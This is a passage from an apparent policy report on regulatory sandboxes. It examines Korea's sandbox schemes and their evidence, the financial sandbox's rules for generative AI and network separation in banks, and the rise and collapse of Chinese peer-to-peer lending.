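If a rule blocks the product, the firm can apply for a *demonstration exemption*, which lets it test the product for up to two years, usually within limits on place or scale. The exemption can be extended once, and it is available even if existing law provides no way to license the product. The sponsoring ministry and the regulator supervise the test together. The firm must make it easy for users to find out about the exemption and how long it lasts, and it reports its results shortly before the term ends. The regulator then decides whether the law needs to change.

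A *temporary permit* is for a product that is ready for sale but has no suitable standard in the law. It also lasts two years and can be extended once, and the ministry is supposed to write the missing rule during that time. Under the industrial and regional laws, the permit continues if the rule is still missing after the extension. 金 asks how a temporary permit then differs in practice from an ordinary one.

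A firm with this kind of temporary permit can keep selling until the ministry acts, but a firm with a demonstration exemption has traditionally had to stop when the exemption expired, even if its test went well and the ministry was merely slow. Most complaints about Korea's sandboxes concern being forced to stop in this way.

The sandbox laws also hold firms liable for harm. In most cases the firm must take out liability insurance or, if no insurer will cover it, agree a compensation plan with the authorities. It must pay for injuries and losses unless it proves that it acted without intent or negligence, which reverses the usual burden of proof. The review committee can add other conditions. For example, Wehome, a home-sharing platform, could at first offer Korean guests only homes within a kilometre of a subway station, for no more than 180 days a year, and each host had to live on the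 premises.

### Eight schemes and their reviewers

Six ministries and commissions run eight schemes. Industry and finance account for about three-quarters of the approvals that Kim and Cho count.

| Scheme | Body in charge | First approvals | Approvals to August 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial convergence | Ministry of Trade, Industry and Energy | 2019 | 829 |
| Financial innovation | Financial Services Commission | 2019 | 757 |
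| ICT convergence | Ministry of Science and ICT | 2019 | 282 |
| Regulation-free special zones | Ministry of SMEs and Startups | 2019 | 103 |
| Smart cities | Ministry of Land, Infrastructure and Transport | 2020 | 56 |
| Mobility | Ministry of Land, Infrastructure and Transport | 2024 | 51 |
| R&D special zones | Ministry of Science and ICT | 2021 | 46 |
| Circular economy | Ministry of Environment | 2024 | 12 |

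"Convergence" is the Korean term for products that combine technologies from different industries, such as a robot that also collects medical data. These products are the most likely to fall under several ministries, but the sandbox schemes are divided by ministry. A report by the Korea Legislation Research Institute, *Focusing on the issue of the system coherence in the Legislation*, found that the schemes' laws differ considerably in their definitions, entry requirements, procedures and follow-up. One maker of emission-reducing car parts waited a month to learn that it should have applied to a different programme.

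That example comes from Moon and Jang's *They Said They Would Really Let Us Do Business*, which describes the review as it worked in 2020. An application goes through a legal check, an examination by the ministry responsible for the rule, a preliminary committee of experts and finally a special committee, which at that time met about every two months. In the ICT scheme, the science minister chairs the final committee, and at least half its members come from outside government. The prime minister chairs the final committee for regional zones, where a province or city applies on behalf of its firms.

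The examination by the affected ministry is the hardest step in practice. The sponsoring ministry wants new products in its industry, while the affected ministry is responsible for the rule and takes the blame if something goes wrong. The affected ministry can't always veto an application, but it can ask for more documents and propose conditions. In 2020, some pharmaceutical and biohealth firms told Moon and Jang that they did not dare to apply because they were sure established interests would object. No count of applications, approvals or investment includes these firms.

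### What the totals for investment and jobs can show

A March 2022 government white paper, *신기술이 빛을 보게 하다* (roughly, "Letting new technology see the light"), credited the sandboxes' first three years with 4.8 trillion won of investment, 150 billion won of extra sales and about 6,000 new jobs. By February 2023, according to Koo's *4 Years of Regulatory Sandbox Attracting 10.5 Trillion KRW Investment*, the government was reporting 860 approvals, more than 10.5 trillion won of investment (roughly $8 billion), over 400 billion won of extra sales and about 11,000 jobs. The number of approvals has since more than doubled.

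These figures describe what happened at approved firms but include no comparison group, so they do not show how much of it the sandboxes caused. If an approved robot maker raised 20 billion won after getting its exemption, the government's total includes all 20 billion, even if similar firms without an exemption raised 15 billion each in the same years. The totals also cannot show whether investors would otherwise have put the money into another Korean firm.

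Selection effects are probably large, since the ministries look for promising and innovative projects. The investment total also seems to depend heavily on a few cases. Between the two announcements, approvals rose by about a third, from 632 to 860, while the investment figure more than doubled. A handful of factories or large funding rounds could produce such a jump, in which case the average of 12 billion won per approval would be a poor guide to the typical participant.

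The sales figure is somewhat better evidence than the investment figure, because a product the law really forbade would have had no sales without the sandbox exemption. But sales of 400 billion won are small next to 10.5 trillion won of investment, and some customers will have bought the new product instead of an older one.

The white paper also reported that nearly 90% of participating firms were satisfied. Korean businesses as a whole were much less satisfied with the government's regulatory reforms in general. In a 2020 poll by the Federation of Korean Industries, 8.3% of firms were satisfied with those reforms and 18.4% were dissatisfied. The two surveys used different questions and sampled different groups, and firms that have just received an exemption are likely to view the program favorably.

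Bae and Shin (2021), in *IPA를 활용한 정부 규제혁신정책의 성과분석*, surveyed 100 companies in fields such as data analysis, apps and AI in September and October 2020. Most had fewer than 100 employees. Each company rated a list of features on a five-point scale, once for importance and once for satisfaction. Importance-performance analysis, a method from marketing, then sorts the features by whether they fall above or below the average on each scale. Features with above-average importance and below-average satisfaction are the first to fix.

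Only 17 of the 100 firms had applied to a sandbox, were taking part in one or said they knew the system well, and only those 17 rated it. Seven of them had no direct experience of it. The 17 firms put two features in the "fix first" group, the scheme's legal foundations and the expertise of the people who judge applications. They were happier with officials' diligence and the speed of selection. The speed of legal changes after a test scored below average on both scales, perhaps because few firms had reached the end of a test by then.

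With 17 answers, a feature could move from one group to another if two or three firms had answered differently. The method also ranks features against each other, so some would fall below average even in an excellent scheme. Bae and Shin acknowledge the small sample and say they did not measure economic effects because it was too early for them to appear.

Researchers could do a stronger study of Korea's sandboxes because the ministries know when each firm applied, when it got its exemption and which firms they turned down. The ministries have approved firms steadily since 2019, so researchers could compare early entrants with later ones, as Cornelli and colleagues did for the UK. Neither Bae and Shin nor Kim and Cho attempt this comparison.

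### How quickly the rules change

Regulator learning is easier to study in Korea than in the UK, because Korea's sandbox laws expect successful tests to lead to new rules. Early progress was slow. Lee reported in *Acceleration of 'Regulatory Sandbox' Legal Revisions... 9 Completed, 64 in Preparation* that in April 2020, 15 months after the first schemes opened, the government had finished changing the rules for 9 of 227 approved projects and partly changed them for 18. By the end of 2021 it had finished doing so for 132 of 632. Kim and Cho cite 372 completed adjustments for 1,737 projects in January 2025. Both later figures are about 21%, so rule changes have grown about as fast as approvals but have not caught up.

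Kim and Cho then asked why some rules change faster than others. For each project, they measured the time from approval to a change in the relevant law, lower-level regulation or technical standard, and sorted the results into five classes.

| Time from approval to rule change | Projects | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Under 6 months | 195 | 14.2% |
| 6 to 12 months | 141 | 10.3% |
| 12 to 24 months | 325 | 23.7% |
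| 24 to 36 months | 216 | 15.7% |
| Over 36 months, or no change | 497 | 36.2% |

The table covers 1,374 projects, which Kim and Cho describe as those with completed legal adjustments. That total is hard to reconcile with the 372 adjustments they cite for January 2025. Part of the difference arises because the slowest class, according to its label, includes projects whose rules had not changed. Without that class, 877 projects remain, still more than twice 372.

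The study also runs seven months longer, and it may count minor changes to technical standards that the official tally leaves out. Or, if one rule change settles several projects with the same business model, Kim and Cho may count each project while the official figure counts the change once. Each change would then have covered between two and three projects on average. That is plausible, but the government's earlier tallies seem to have counted projects too, so this may not be the explanation. The safest estimate is that between a fifth and two-fifths of approved projects have led to a rule change, depending on what counts as a change.

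To explain the differences in speed, Kim and Cho measured firms' activity around each technology by patent applications, consumers' activity by searches on the Korean search engine Naver, and media activity by news articles. They then used an ordered logistic regression to estimate how each measure shifts the odds that a project falls into a faster class.

More news coverage was associated with faster change, with each step on the study's logarithmic scale of coverage nearly doubling the odds of a faster class. More consumer interest was associated with slower change, and each extra point on the 0-to-100 search index lowered the odds of a faster class by about 2%. The effect of patenting is unclear because the standard error was almost eight times the size of the estimate.

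These results apply to periods of conservative government, because the regression lets the effects differ by the party in power. Under progressive governments, consumer interest had practically no effect and news coverage had a much weaker one, at about 17% per step. The news coverage could also be a result of a coming rule change rather than its cause, since newspapers write about a technology when a ministry announces that it will legalise it. The effect of consumer interest might be negative because hotels and other established businesses fight popular services, such as home-sharing, the hardest, but the study does not test this.

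Kim and Cho also found that rules changed much more slowly under progressive governments, with the odds of a faster class only about a sixth as high. This may be partly an artefact of timing. Korea had a conservative government from May 2022 to June 2025, and the data end in August 2025. For a project approved after August 2022, the data can therefore include a rule change only if it came within 36 months, while projects approved under the earlier progressive government had time for slower changes. If the researchers classified projects by the government in office at approval and left out recent projects still waiting for a change, the conservative years would look faster even if every ministry had worked at the same pace throughout. If they instead put those projects in the slowest class, the conservative years would look slower.

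The government has tried to speed up learning directly. Since late 2024 it has run a "planned" sandbox, in which officials choose a rule to test and then recruit firms, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Government Officially Launches 'Planning-Type Regulatory Sandbox' for Task Discovery*. This partly answers Allen's objection that regulators learn only about the firms that volunteer for a sandbox. In 2025 the government also issued common guidelines for all the schemes. In *AI, 안전 검증하면서 혁신으로 나아가야*, the patent attorney 권 (Kwon, 2026) attributes the guidelines to recurring complaints about excessive conditions, vague measures of success and late changes to the law.

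From 2026, ministries in the industrial scheme must finish revising the law before an exemption expires. Previously, they only had to begin revising it after granting the exemption. If they now miss the deadline, the exemption continues. Demonstration exemptions can also run for up to four years and temporary permits for three, each with a two-year extension (The Asia Business Daily, *Regulatory Sandbox Accelerated and Startup Criteria Eased*). The continuation clause matters most, because a firm no longer loses its exemption when a ministry is late.

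### Waiting times and the fall in ICT applications

Under the ICT law, applicants are supposed to get a result within 30 days. In July 2023, approval took four to five months on average, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Ministry of Government Legislation Submits Regulatory Sandbox Fast-Track Bill to National Assembly*. Some waits are much longer. In May 2026, KT, a telecoms company, got approval for a local phone service that runs over its mobile network, after waiting more than a year because ministries disagreed about it.

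Much of this time does not count towards the limit. Firms usually discuss a project with a support agency before they formally apply, and the count starts only once they have applied. It also pauses while a firm gathers extra documents. Yun describes a start-up with an AI care robot that approached the ICT scheme in May 2026 and was still in preliminary talks four months later. Officials had not decided whether the robot was a medical device or a welfare aid for daily life, which fall under different rules.

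Approval does not always end the wait either, because a firm exempted from one rule may still need permission under another. The sandbox allowed one firm to sell genetic tests directly to consumers, but more than a year later the business had not properly started because an ethics board chosen by the health ministry was still reviewing it.

Applications to the ICT scheme have fallen sharply:

| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026, to July |
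|---|---|---|---|
| Applications | 110 | 67 | 33 |
| Exemptions and permits granted | 51 | 45 | 8 |

The 33 applications were 30% fewer than the 47 in the same months of 2025. New requests for demonstration exemptions fell from 32 to 19 over the same period. Yet interest in AI was growing. Yun counts 12 new projects by July, 11 of them involving AI, compared with 4 new projects a year earlier.

Yun's sources blame the fall in ICT applications on delay and poor prospects of lasting reform, and the small number of approvals in 2026 supports them. But the ICT scheme is one of eight, and approvals across all schemes nearly doubled in 2024, from 279 to 549. The first eight months of 2025 added 448, more than half of them in finance. Some ICT firms may have gone to a different ministry. Others may no longer need an exemption because the rules have changed, in which case a fall in applications would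 be a sign of success. Application counts alone don't show which explanation is right, and a survey of firms that considered applying but didn't would be more useful.

Repeat approvals are stronger evidence of a problem. The ICT committee has approved several nearly identical services for storing belongings in cities, and several for holding electronic meetings of urban redevelopment associations. Home-sharing, a business model more than ten years old, still depends on demonstration exemptions because the legislation has not passed. Lucent Block, which sells small stakes in buildings, had to extend its financial exemption for the same reason.

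When officials grant the same exemption again, they already know enough about the business to allow it but have not made the permission general. Hellmann and colleagues describe UK crowdfunding platforms that could copy a method once the FCA had accepted it from a competitor. A Korean competitor has to apply for its own exemption, whereas under a negative list it could start without one.

The government has responded mainly by speeding up approval for products like those already in a sandbox. The 2023 bill aimed to cut approval to two months, and since 2026 the industrial scheme has given ministries 15 days instead of 30 to comment. This helps individual firms, but it may also weaken the pressure for a general rule, since ministries find it easier to keep granting quick exemptions than to amend a statute.

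On 20 August 2026 Prime Minister Han Seong-sook announced a broader reform. It would require ministries to revise the law after a test and create a single support centre under the prime minister's office, so that firms no longer have to work out which of the eight schemes to approach. Lee Won-woo replied that a single centre would achieve little unless somebody has the power to settle disputes between ministries. The KT case suggests that Lee is right, because KT's delay came from such a dispute, not from trouble finding the right office.

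### Harm to users and bystanders

The totals the government announced in 2022 and 2023 cover investment, sales and jobs, but not injuries, insurance claims or suspended tests. 권 argues that regulators should publish why tests failed or stopped, as well as success stories, so that they can use them when writing the next rules.

A count of serious accidents would be informative because Korea has so many projects. If there were none in 2,136 projects, the upper limit on the true rate would be about 0.14%, compared with about 7% for the 41 early UK tests. That rate would be an average over very different activities, from loan comparison to hydrogen, so it would be a poor guide to the risk of the most dangerous ones.

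Under the sandbox laws, a minister can order a firm to pause if its product harms users or threatens their lives or safety, and can cancel an exemption if the firm breaks its conditions or cannot achieve the purpose of the test. The ICT law requires cancellation if the firm obtained its exemption dishonestly. The financial regulator, however, needs other agencies' consent before it can order a service to stop. 金 thinks it should stop the service first and seek consent afterwards, because a delay could cause large losses in a financial panic.

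The insurance requirement may protect victims less than it appears to. 金 doubts that small firms can afford premiums for risks that no insurer has priced before, and points out that the laws have no specific provision for a company that injures people and then goes bankrupt. The laws also leave the procedure for paying victims largely undefined.

Another danger arises when a test succeeds and the rules change, as happened with electric scooters. In July 2019 the industrial committee granted a demonstration exemption for shared scooters. Traffic law required riders to have a licence and protective gear, and the committee attached the safety measures the police requested. In December 2020 a general reform went much further and let people ride without a licence and without a penalty for not wearing a helmet. Korea's road traffic authority recorded 897 scooter accidents in 2020 and 1,735 in 2021.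 An amendment that took effect in May 2021 restored the licence requirement and added penalties.

More people were riding scooters by then, so the new rules did not necessarily cause the increase. Still, a trial that required licences and helmets could not have shown what would happen without them. Any sandbox with strict conditions has the same problem, because the conditions that protect the people in the test also limit what it can show about ordinary use.

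In the newer AI projects, many of the people at risk never agreed to take part. In May 2026 the science ministry approved an AI system for treating severely injured patients, which records video in the trauma room. Because many of these patients are unconscious, the hospital may record first and ask for consent later, provided it removes identifying details. On the same day the ministry allowed delivery robots to use unblurred street video, and in July it approved a service that checks calls on the user's phone for the voice patterns of known fraudsters. 권 observes that the patients, pedestrians and callers did not apply to any sandbox. Limits on data access and storage, and plans for false alarms, therefore need as much testing as the technology.

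### From exemption to statute: personal data for AI

The clearest recent example of a sandbox experiment becoming a general rule also involves video of this kind. A robot or car learns to recognise people partly from their faces and movements, and blurring the footage removes some of that information. But the original footage shows identifiable pedestrians and number plates, so Korea's Personal Information Protection Act applies to it. Kakao Mobility, a transport company, and Woowa Brothers, which runs a food delivery service, could train their AI on original footage only after getting exemptions. Developers of tools against phone fraud also needed exemptions to use real voice recordings.

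On 20 August 2026, the day of the prime minister's announcement, the National Assembly amended the act. A developer will be able to use personal data that it collected lawfully to develop AI if it meets several conditions:

- Anonymous data, or data with names and other identifiers replaced, would not be enough for the purpose.
- The project serves a public or social need.
- The developer adopts stronger safeguards.
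- The Personal Information Protection Commission reviews the use and approves it.

The amendment takes effect six months after promulgation, so no one can benefit from it before late February 2027. Developers had already spent years in the sandbox, and Yun cites the delay as an example of how slowly exemptions become law.

The change still goes further than anything the FCA reported from its first year. A firm with a suitable project will no longer need a place in a sandbox or be limited to a two- or four-year term, and every firm will face the same conditions. But the last condition keeps the approval-first default, because the Commission must still decide before the developer may begin. Korea has replaced a temporary exception with a permanent way to apply for permission, and how permissive that is will depend on how quickly the Commission decides and how often it refuses.

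## Korea's financial sandbox and generative AI in banks

Finance accounts for about a third of the approvals in Korea's sandboxes, and the financial sandbox has become the usual way for Korean banks to use AI models from outside companies. Under the Special Act on Support for Financial Innovation, the Financial Services Commission (FSC) can designate a product as an "innovative financial service" and temporarily exempt it from particular rules.

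### How firms enter and leave

Firms apply during a set period, which for the third quarter of 2026 ran from 14 to 30 September. A review committee then has up to 120 days to examine each application, and the FSC makes the final decision at a regular meeting, as 이 (Lee, 2026) explains in *금융위, 3분기 혁신금융서비스 정기신청 개시*. Applicants can get free advice from 73 experts in fields such as law, patents and accounting.

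*금융위, 중고거래 카드결제·공동대출 등 혁신금융 24건 신규 지정* (도 [Do], 2026) reports that the FSC designated 24 services on 7 October 2026, bringing the total to 1,164. Three of the 24 are ordinary financial products. Naver Financial can now let people use credit cards to buy second-hand goods from each other. Toss Bank and Gwangju Bank can now lend to businesses jointly, with each bank checking the application and providing half the money. Mirae Asset Securities no longer needs a meeting or video call to explain an investment account and can use a recorded video instead. The other 21 all use generative AI.

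Some customer protections are built into the products. Naver holds the buyer's money until the buyer confirms the purchase, and Mirae's customers can put questions to a chatbot or a human adviser. Korea's sandbox laws also usually require insurance or an agreed compensation plan.

A designation lasts up to two years, and the FSC can extend it. The best outcome for a designated firm is a change in the general rules that removes the need for an exemption. For example, several brokerages sell fractions of foreign shares under exemptions. One of them, SK Securities, asked for a permanent rule, and the government is amending the law so that 18 brokerages can offer the service without an exemption. In the meantime, the FSC has extended another brokerage's exemption for two years. If new rules create a licence instead, a designated firm has to apply for it and may be refused.

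The number of applications is less certain. The Datasphere Initiative's *Korea's Financial Sandbox* gives 2,211 but no date. If that count is older than the October total, the FSC has designated at most about half of the services that firms have proposed. The totals also count permissions rather than products on the market. According to the FSC's launch figures, only about a quarter of the designated generative AI services had started by April 2026.

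### Finda's loan-comparison app

Finda, whose app uses AI to help people compare loans from many lenders, is the Datasphere Initiative's main example of success. It refined the service under a sandbox exemption, grew quickly, and raised $37 million in 2023.

If the law blocked the app, the exemption was necessary for this growth, but it may not have been the main cause. Online lending grew in many countries in these years, and investors might have backed Finda's founders in some other business. Finda is also an example picked for its success. Neither its history nor the two Korean studies described earlier provide a comparison group like those in the UK funding studies.

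### Lucent Block and the two-licence limit

Lucent Block lets people buy and sell small stakes in commercial property. The FSC designated its platform for an exemption in 2021, then extended the exemption because the permanent rules were late. *Pioneer to outsider* (Lee, 2026) reports that the company attracted 500,000 customers and raised about 30 billion won through the platform. That is an average of 60,000 won, or about $40, per customer, though many may have opened an account without investing.

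In September 2025 the FSC announced that it planned to license no more than two permanent exchanges for this kind of investment. It argued that if early trading were spread over many platforms, investors would struggle to find buyers for their stakes (문 (Moon, 2026), in *루센트블록 탈락 부른 '2곳 제한'*). This concern is reasonable, but the limit meant that one of the three applicants would fail even if all three were competent.

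The other two applicants were consortia led by much larger institutions. KDX included the Korea Exchange, which runs the country's main stock market, and the other consortium was led by Nextrade, an alternative trading platform. On 13 February 2026 the FSC gave both preliminary approval and rejected Lucent Block. Asia Business Daily's *Despite the controversy, FSC sticks to its 'fractional exchange' decision* gives the outside evaluators' scores as 750 for Nextrade's group, 725 for KDX and 653 for Lucent Block.

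The FSC took the unusual step of publishing a 19-page explanation. Park, in *Fractional investment license mentioned by President Lee*, sets out its reasons:

- Lucent Block had much less capital than its rivals, and its plans for raising more depended on circumstances.
- It had experience of running a platform but no long-term strategy for an exchange, and its internal rules were inadequate.
- The largest shareholder and related parties held 51%, so the FSC regarded it as one person's company and not a real consortium.

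Lucent Block disputes the last point and says the 51% figure is untrue, as Jin reports in *Lucentblock rebuts FSC assessment criteria*.

The FSC was judging whether Lucent Block could be trusted with a different and larger role. None of these reasons involved losses that the company's customers had already suffered. The sandbox had allowed it to run a temporary sales channel, whereas a licensed exchange can serve any issuer of the same type of security. The FSC holds that time in the sandbox guarantees neither a licence nor an exclusive right to the business. Lawmakers had considered letting sandbox firms continue automatically but left that out of the law.

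The FSC is right that a successful small trial is weak evidence of fitness to run an exchange. Capital matters most in a crisis, and the trial may not have included one. But the scores only rank the applicants, so they do not show whether Lucent Block would have met a fixed standard if there were no limit on the number of licences.

The dispute is now mainly about the limit itself. Lucent Block's chief executive, Huh Se-young, says the FSC adopted it through a briefing and never formally voted on it. The FSC first told the National Assembly that it had passed a resolution, then corrected itself and said officials had reported the plan. On 9 November 2026 a group of lawyers announced that it would request the records and check whether the FSC had followed the licensing procedure in Article 21 of the Special Act. About 50 lawyers supported the statement. They also want the FSC to publish how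 it judges the results of sandbox tests, and to let rejected firms fix their weaknesses and apply again. The FSC's chairman, Lee Eog-weon, has said it may grant further licences if market conditions justify them.

Lucent Block has meanwhile stopped new transactions. It still pays dividends and manages the properties for existing customers, but they can no longer sell their stakes on the platform. Any plan for leaving a sandbox therefore needs to cover customers' investments as well as the firm. Hwang Seokjin, a professor at Dongguk University, told Asia Business Daily that sandbox periods should be shorter and renewals much stricter. Shorter periods would limit the number of customers in this position, but they would do little about late legislation, which led to Lucent Block's extensions.

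The case is a partial success for regulator learning. Korea now has a permanent licence, open to other firms, for a kind of trading that previously needed an exemption. But Lucent Block, which took the early risk, did not get a licence. If other start-ups expect the same treatment, fewer will volunteer to go first. Under a permissive default, Lucent Block would not have needed a new approval to keep trading.

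### Why banks needed an exemption to use AI

Korean financial firms must keep the internal systems that handle customer and transaction data separate from the internet. The rule dates from 2013, according to Daum's *Network separation rules for financial firms set for easing*, and is meant to stop hackers from reaching those systems. It was not written with generative AI in mind, but it blocked most generative AI models because it stops a bank's internal software from sending questions to a model on another company's servers.

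In August 2024 the FSC and the Financial Supervisory Service, which inspects financial firms, published a plan to relax the rule in stages. From September, firms could apply through the sandbox to use outside generative models, one service at a time. Reviewers considered how innovative the service was, how it would benefit consumers and whether its security was adequate, according to Asia Business Daily's *Increasing Use of Generative AI*.

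The exemptions let firms process personal credit data with these models if they first replace the details that identify customers. *Fintech 2026* (Choi, Han and colleagues, 2026) adds that the FSC may require stronger security and particular terms in the contract with a foreign AI provider. The contract terms are important because the FSC has little direct power over foreign model developers.

By 15 April 2026 the FSC had designated 169 generative AI services, and firms had launched 45 of them, or 27% (Asia Business Daily's *AI Financial Service Launches Accelerated* (2026)). Many of the exemptions were recent and banks need time to build the services, so those not yet launched had not necessarily failed. The approval process also caused delays. Each designation applied to a particular model, so a firm that wanted to change models had to apply again, even if the change had little effect on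 security. Developers release new models every few months, and a bank could spend much of that time waiting for permission to use one that was already out of date.

Since April, a firm has only had to check the security effects of a change and submit a written form. The Financial Security Institute, which supports the industry on cybersecurity, then sorts the change into one of three levels. If the change is minor, the firm can launch immediately. If it is moderate, the firm must propose its own security measures and wait for the institute to evaluate them. A significant change still goes through the older procedure.

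This is a sensible way to regulate a product that changes often, but it relies on the institute to recognise significant changes. A new version can behave differently even when its connection to the bank's systems stays the same. The three levels concern security, so a change that leaves the model just as secure but makes its advice to customers worse could still count as minor.

### From single exemptions to general rules

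The FSC went further with ordinary cloud software, such as programs for managing staff performance or sharing work between offices. Since 20 April 2026, financial firms have been able to use it on their internal networks without applying to the sandbox. The Financial Security Institute must screen each program beforehand, and firms must secure the devices that connect to it and check their own compliance every six months. The exemption excludes software that handles customers' identification or credit data, according to the FSC's *Financial Companies Will be Able to Use Cloud-based Software as a Service* (2026). A firm still needs sandbox approval to use such software, even if it disguises the personal data.

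This took about 20 months from the August 2024 plan, which is fast by the standards of Korea's other sandboxes. It also changes the default for the firm, which no longer needs the FSC's permission for each use, although the software still needs prior screening. The general exemption does not replace the sandbox route for generative AI, so the FSC was still approving those services in October.

Security, a reason to keep the rule, also became a reason to relax it. In May 2026 the Financial Services Commission (FSC) met the security chiefs of large financial firms to discuss the threat from Mythos, an Anthropic model with strong hacking abilities. Banks wanted to use similar models to find weaknesses in their own systems before attackers did, but the separation rule also blocked this. The FSC's *Network Separation Rules to be Eased in Financial Sector to Boost Innovation* (2026) therefore announced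 a one-year no-action letter for selected firms, which is a promise not to enforce the rule against them. The letter covers only defensive work, and firms must report what they learn so that the FSC can write guidelines for the whole industry.

At first, 49 firms with at least 10 trillion won in assets and 1,000 staff could apply. Ten were using the relief by the summer, according to The Investor, a Korean business news site. In September the FSC lowered the thresholds to 2 trillion won and 300 staff and let some payment companies apply. That made 75 firms eligible, and the FSC planned to choose 15 of them. It reported that frontier models had analysed millions of lines of code within hours and found weaknesses consistently, whatever the skill of the staff using them (도, 2026, *금융권 AI 보안 문턱 낮춘다*). The account does not include the number of weaknesses, how serious they were, or how many of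 them ordinary tools would have missed.

| Date | What the FSC relaxed | What a firm still needs |
|---|---|---|
| From September 2024 | Outside generative AI | Sandbox designation for each service |
| 15 April 2026 | Changes of model in designated services | A written form, and further review if the security effect is more than minor |
| 20 April 2026 | Cloud software without personal data | Screened software and regular security checks |
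| From June 2026 | Frontier AI for cyber defence | Selection by the FSC and a one-year no-action letter |

Park Min-kyu, a member of the National Assembly, said in October that only 20 of the 49 eligible firms had applied for the defensive relief. Park blamed the one-year limit, because a bank has to pay for a new security system without knowing whether it can keep using it. Savings banks have about six security staff on average, so even with permission they would struggle to run such a system alone.

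### Data leaks and the plan to lift the rule

A series of hacks in autumn 2026 complicated the policy. Shinhan Bank and other firms leaked personal data, and about 40,000 records leaked from Yegaram Savings Bank. On 4 October Lee Eog-weon called for AI defences against AI attacks. Two days later, *AI는 AI로 맞선다더니* (박 and 조 [Park and Cho], 2026) reported that the authorities were slowing the relaxation, and called their policy a zigzag.

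The leaks are poor evidence for either side. 도 (2026), in *이억원 금융위원장 "AI 공격은 AI로 막아야"*, does not connect any of them to a sandbox service, so they do not show that the AI exemptions caused harm. They happened while the separation rule was in force, so the rule does not stop every attack. Lee had pointed to weak security in public-facing websites and servers, which cutting off the internal network does little to protect. But nobody can count the attacks that the rule did stop. A useful comparison would track leaks at exempted firms and at other firms of similar size, and would separate leaks through AI services from the rest. The designation totals do not include this information, customers' losses or revoked exemptions.

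In the cost model from the first section, wrongly refusing a safe test loses only the test's benefit. Under this rule, a refusal can also leave customers exposed to an accident if the test would have found a hole in a bank's defences. Requiring approval can therefore increase the harm it is meant to prevent, especially when attackers can use the same models without approval.

Financial firms now run an average of 6.9 AI services each, up 24%, according to 이 (Lee, 2026) in *금감원 "AI 보안 역량 갖춘 금융사, 망분리 전면 해제 검토"*. On 1 December 2026 the FSC announced that it would seek to lift network separation altogether for firms with advanced security. Qualifying firms would no longer need a separate exemption for each AI service. The regulator would approve companies instead of individual products, which would reduce its work but make a mistake about any one company more serious.

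The same plan includes a sandbox for AI agents that make financial transactions for customers (도, 2026, in *금융권 AI 전환 속도 낸다*). The FSC wants common standards for identifying an agent, recording what the customer authorised it to do, and checking the terms of each transaction. It also intends to settle who is liable when an agent causes a loss, because existing consumer law assumes that a person makes the decision. A task force starts work on the details in December. Banks still need the existing exemptions until new rules take effect.

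## Peer-to-peer lending in China: financial technology without prior approval

The UK and Korean sandboxes exempt selected firms from rules that still apply to their competitors. In China, by contrast, peer-to-peer lending was permitted by default. A peer-to-peer platform is a website that matches savers with people or small firms that want to borrow. In its simplest form, it charges a fee and takes no part in the loan. The first Chinese platforms opened in 2006 and 2007, and for about eight years anyone could start one without a financial licence. *Too Much Technology and Too Little Regulation?* (Chen, Deakin and colleagues, 2021) reports that many founders set up their companies as technology consultancies with very little capital.

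China's rules for peer-to-peer lending worked as a negative list. Platforms could match lenders with borrowers because no rule forbade it, but taking deposits without a banking licence and raising money by fraud were offences. No agency had a clear duty to check which of these a platform was doing.

### How matching services turned into banks

State-owned banks lent mainly to state-owned and large firms, so small businesses struggled to borrow. Savers earned about 3% a year on bank deposits, while peer-to-peer platforms offered more than 10%. The government wanted more lending to small firms and more internet businesses. TechNode's *P2P lending in crisis as regulatory bubble pops* (2019) describes the boom as state-backed, because officials promoted the platforms as well as allowing them.

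As competition increased after 2012, platforms began promising to repay lenders' principal if borrowers defaulted. By 2016 almost all of them made this promise, according to *Why did the Peer-to-peer Lending Market Fail in China?* (Huang, 2022). The promise moved the risk of default from the lender to the platform, which usually set aside a reserve to cover it. If defaults exceeded the reserve, the platform could keep its promise only by repaying earlier lenders with new lenders' money, as a Ponzi scheme does, even if nobody had planned one. One well-known platform did the work of a bank without a bank's capital or supervision. An executive told Chen, Deakin and colleagues that it charged borrowers 30% a year, paid lenders 10%, and used the difference to cover the risk.

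Chen, Hu and Zhang (2023), in *Monitoring Fintech Firms*, counted how many platforms opened and closed each year. The table combines their counts with Huang's figures for lending. The closures include orderly ones, in which the platform sold its assets and repaid its lenders.

| Year | Platforms opened | Platforms closed | Closures involving fraud | New lending, $ billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 551 | 78 | 6 | 5.5 |
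| 2014 | 2,128 | 303 | 145 | 23.8 |
| 2015 | 2,652 | 1,299 | 585 | 97.6 |
| 2016 | 904 | 1,717 | 401 | 201.3 |
| 2017 | 420 | 715 | 67 | 327.8 |
| 2018 | 69 | 1,017 | 304 | 207.6 |

Peer-to-peer lending in China grew about sixty-fold in four years, and from 2013 to 2018 it exceeded that in the rest of the world combined. *PS14 Lessons from the rise and fall of Chinese peer-to-peer lending* (Ding, Kavuri and Milne, 2021) describes the period up to 2015 as practically a regulatory vacuum.

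The largest fraud was Ezubao, which opened in July 2014 and failed in December 2015. Its chairman admitted at trial that the company had invented projects to attract money, and its advertising had made it seem that the government endorsed it. About 900,000 people lost money, and thousands protested in the streets. Estimates of the sum range from 38 to 60 billion yuan, probably because some count everything Ezubao took in and others only what it never repaid. Even the lowest estimate comes to about 42,000 yuan ($6,500) per victim. The damage also spread to other platforms, which had a higher risk of default after Ezubao and had to pay more to cover lenders' losses, according to Li's doctoral thesis, *Essays on the Economics of Peer to Peer Lending*.

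### Registration and the run of 2018

The government issued its first guidelines for the industry in 2015 and binding rules in August 2016. The rules limited platforms to matching lenders with borrowers. Platforms could no longer accept deposits or guarantee repayment, and they had to keep customers' money at a bank and register with the local financial regulator. One person could borrow at most 200,000 yuan (about $30,000) on a single platform.

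Platforms found it impossible to register because the requirements were confusing and kept changing. A lawyer in Shenzhen told Chen, Deakin and colleagues that a platform there apparently needed approval from seven departments. It also needed an account at a bank with a subsidiary in the city, which excluded small banks. The big banks had little interest and charged one to two million yuan a year, ten times the previous price. The rules still set no minimum capital, so they burdened every platform without excluding the weakest.

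In December 2017 the government told all platforms to complete registration by the end of June 2018. As the deadline approached, officials found that more than a tenth of the platforms still operating had serious problems. Lenders could not tell which ones were sound, and many withdrew. Li, Li and Chang (2023), in *Bring the shadow to the light*, estimate that the number of investors fell by 73% at smaller platforms and by 47% at the 30 largest. Between June and August 243 platforms failed, which led to more protests. The regulator ordered four state companies that normally handle banks' bad loans to intervene.

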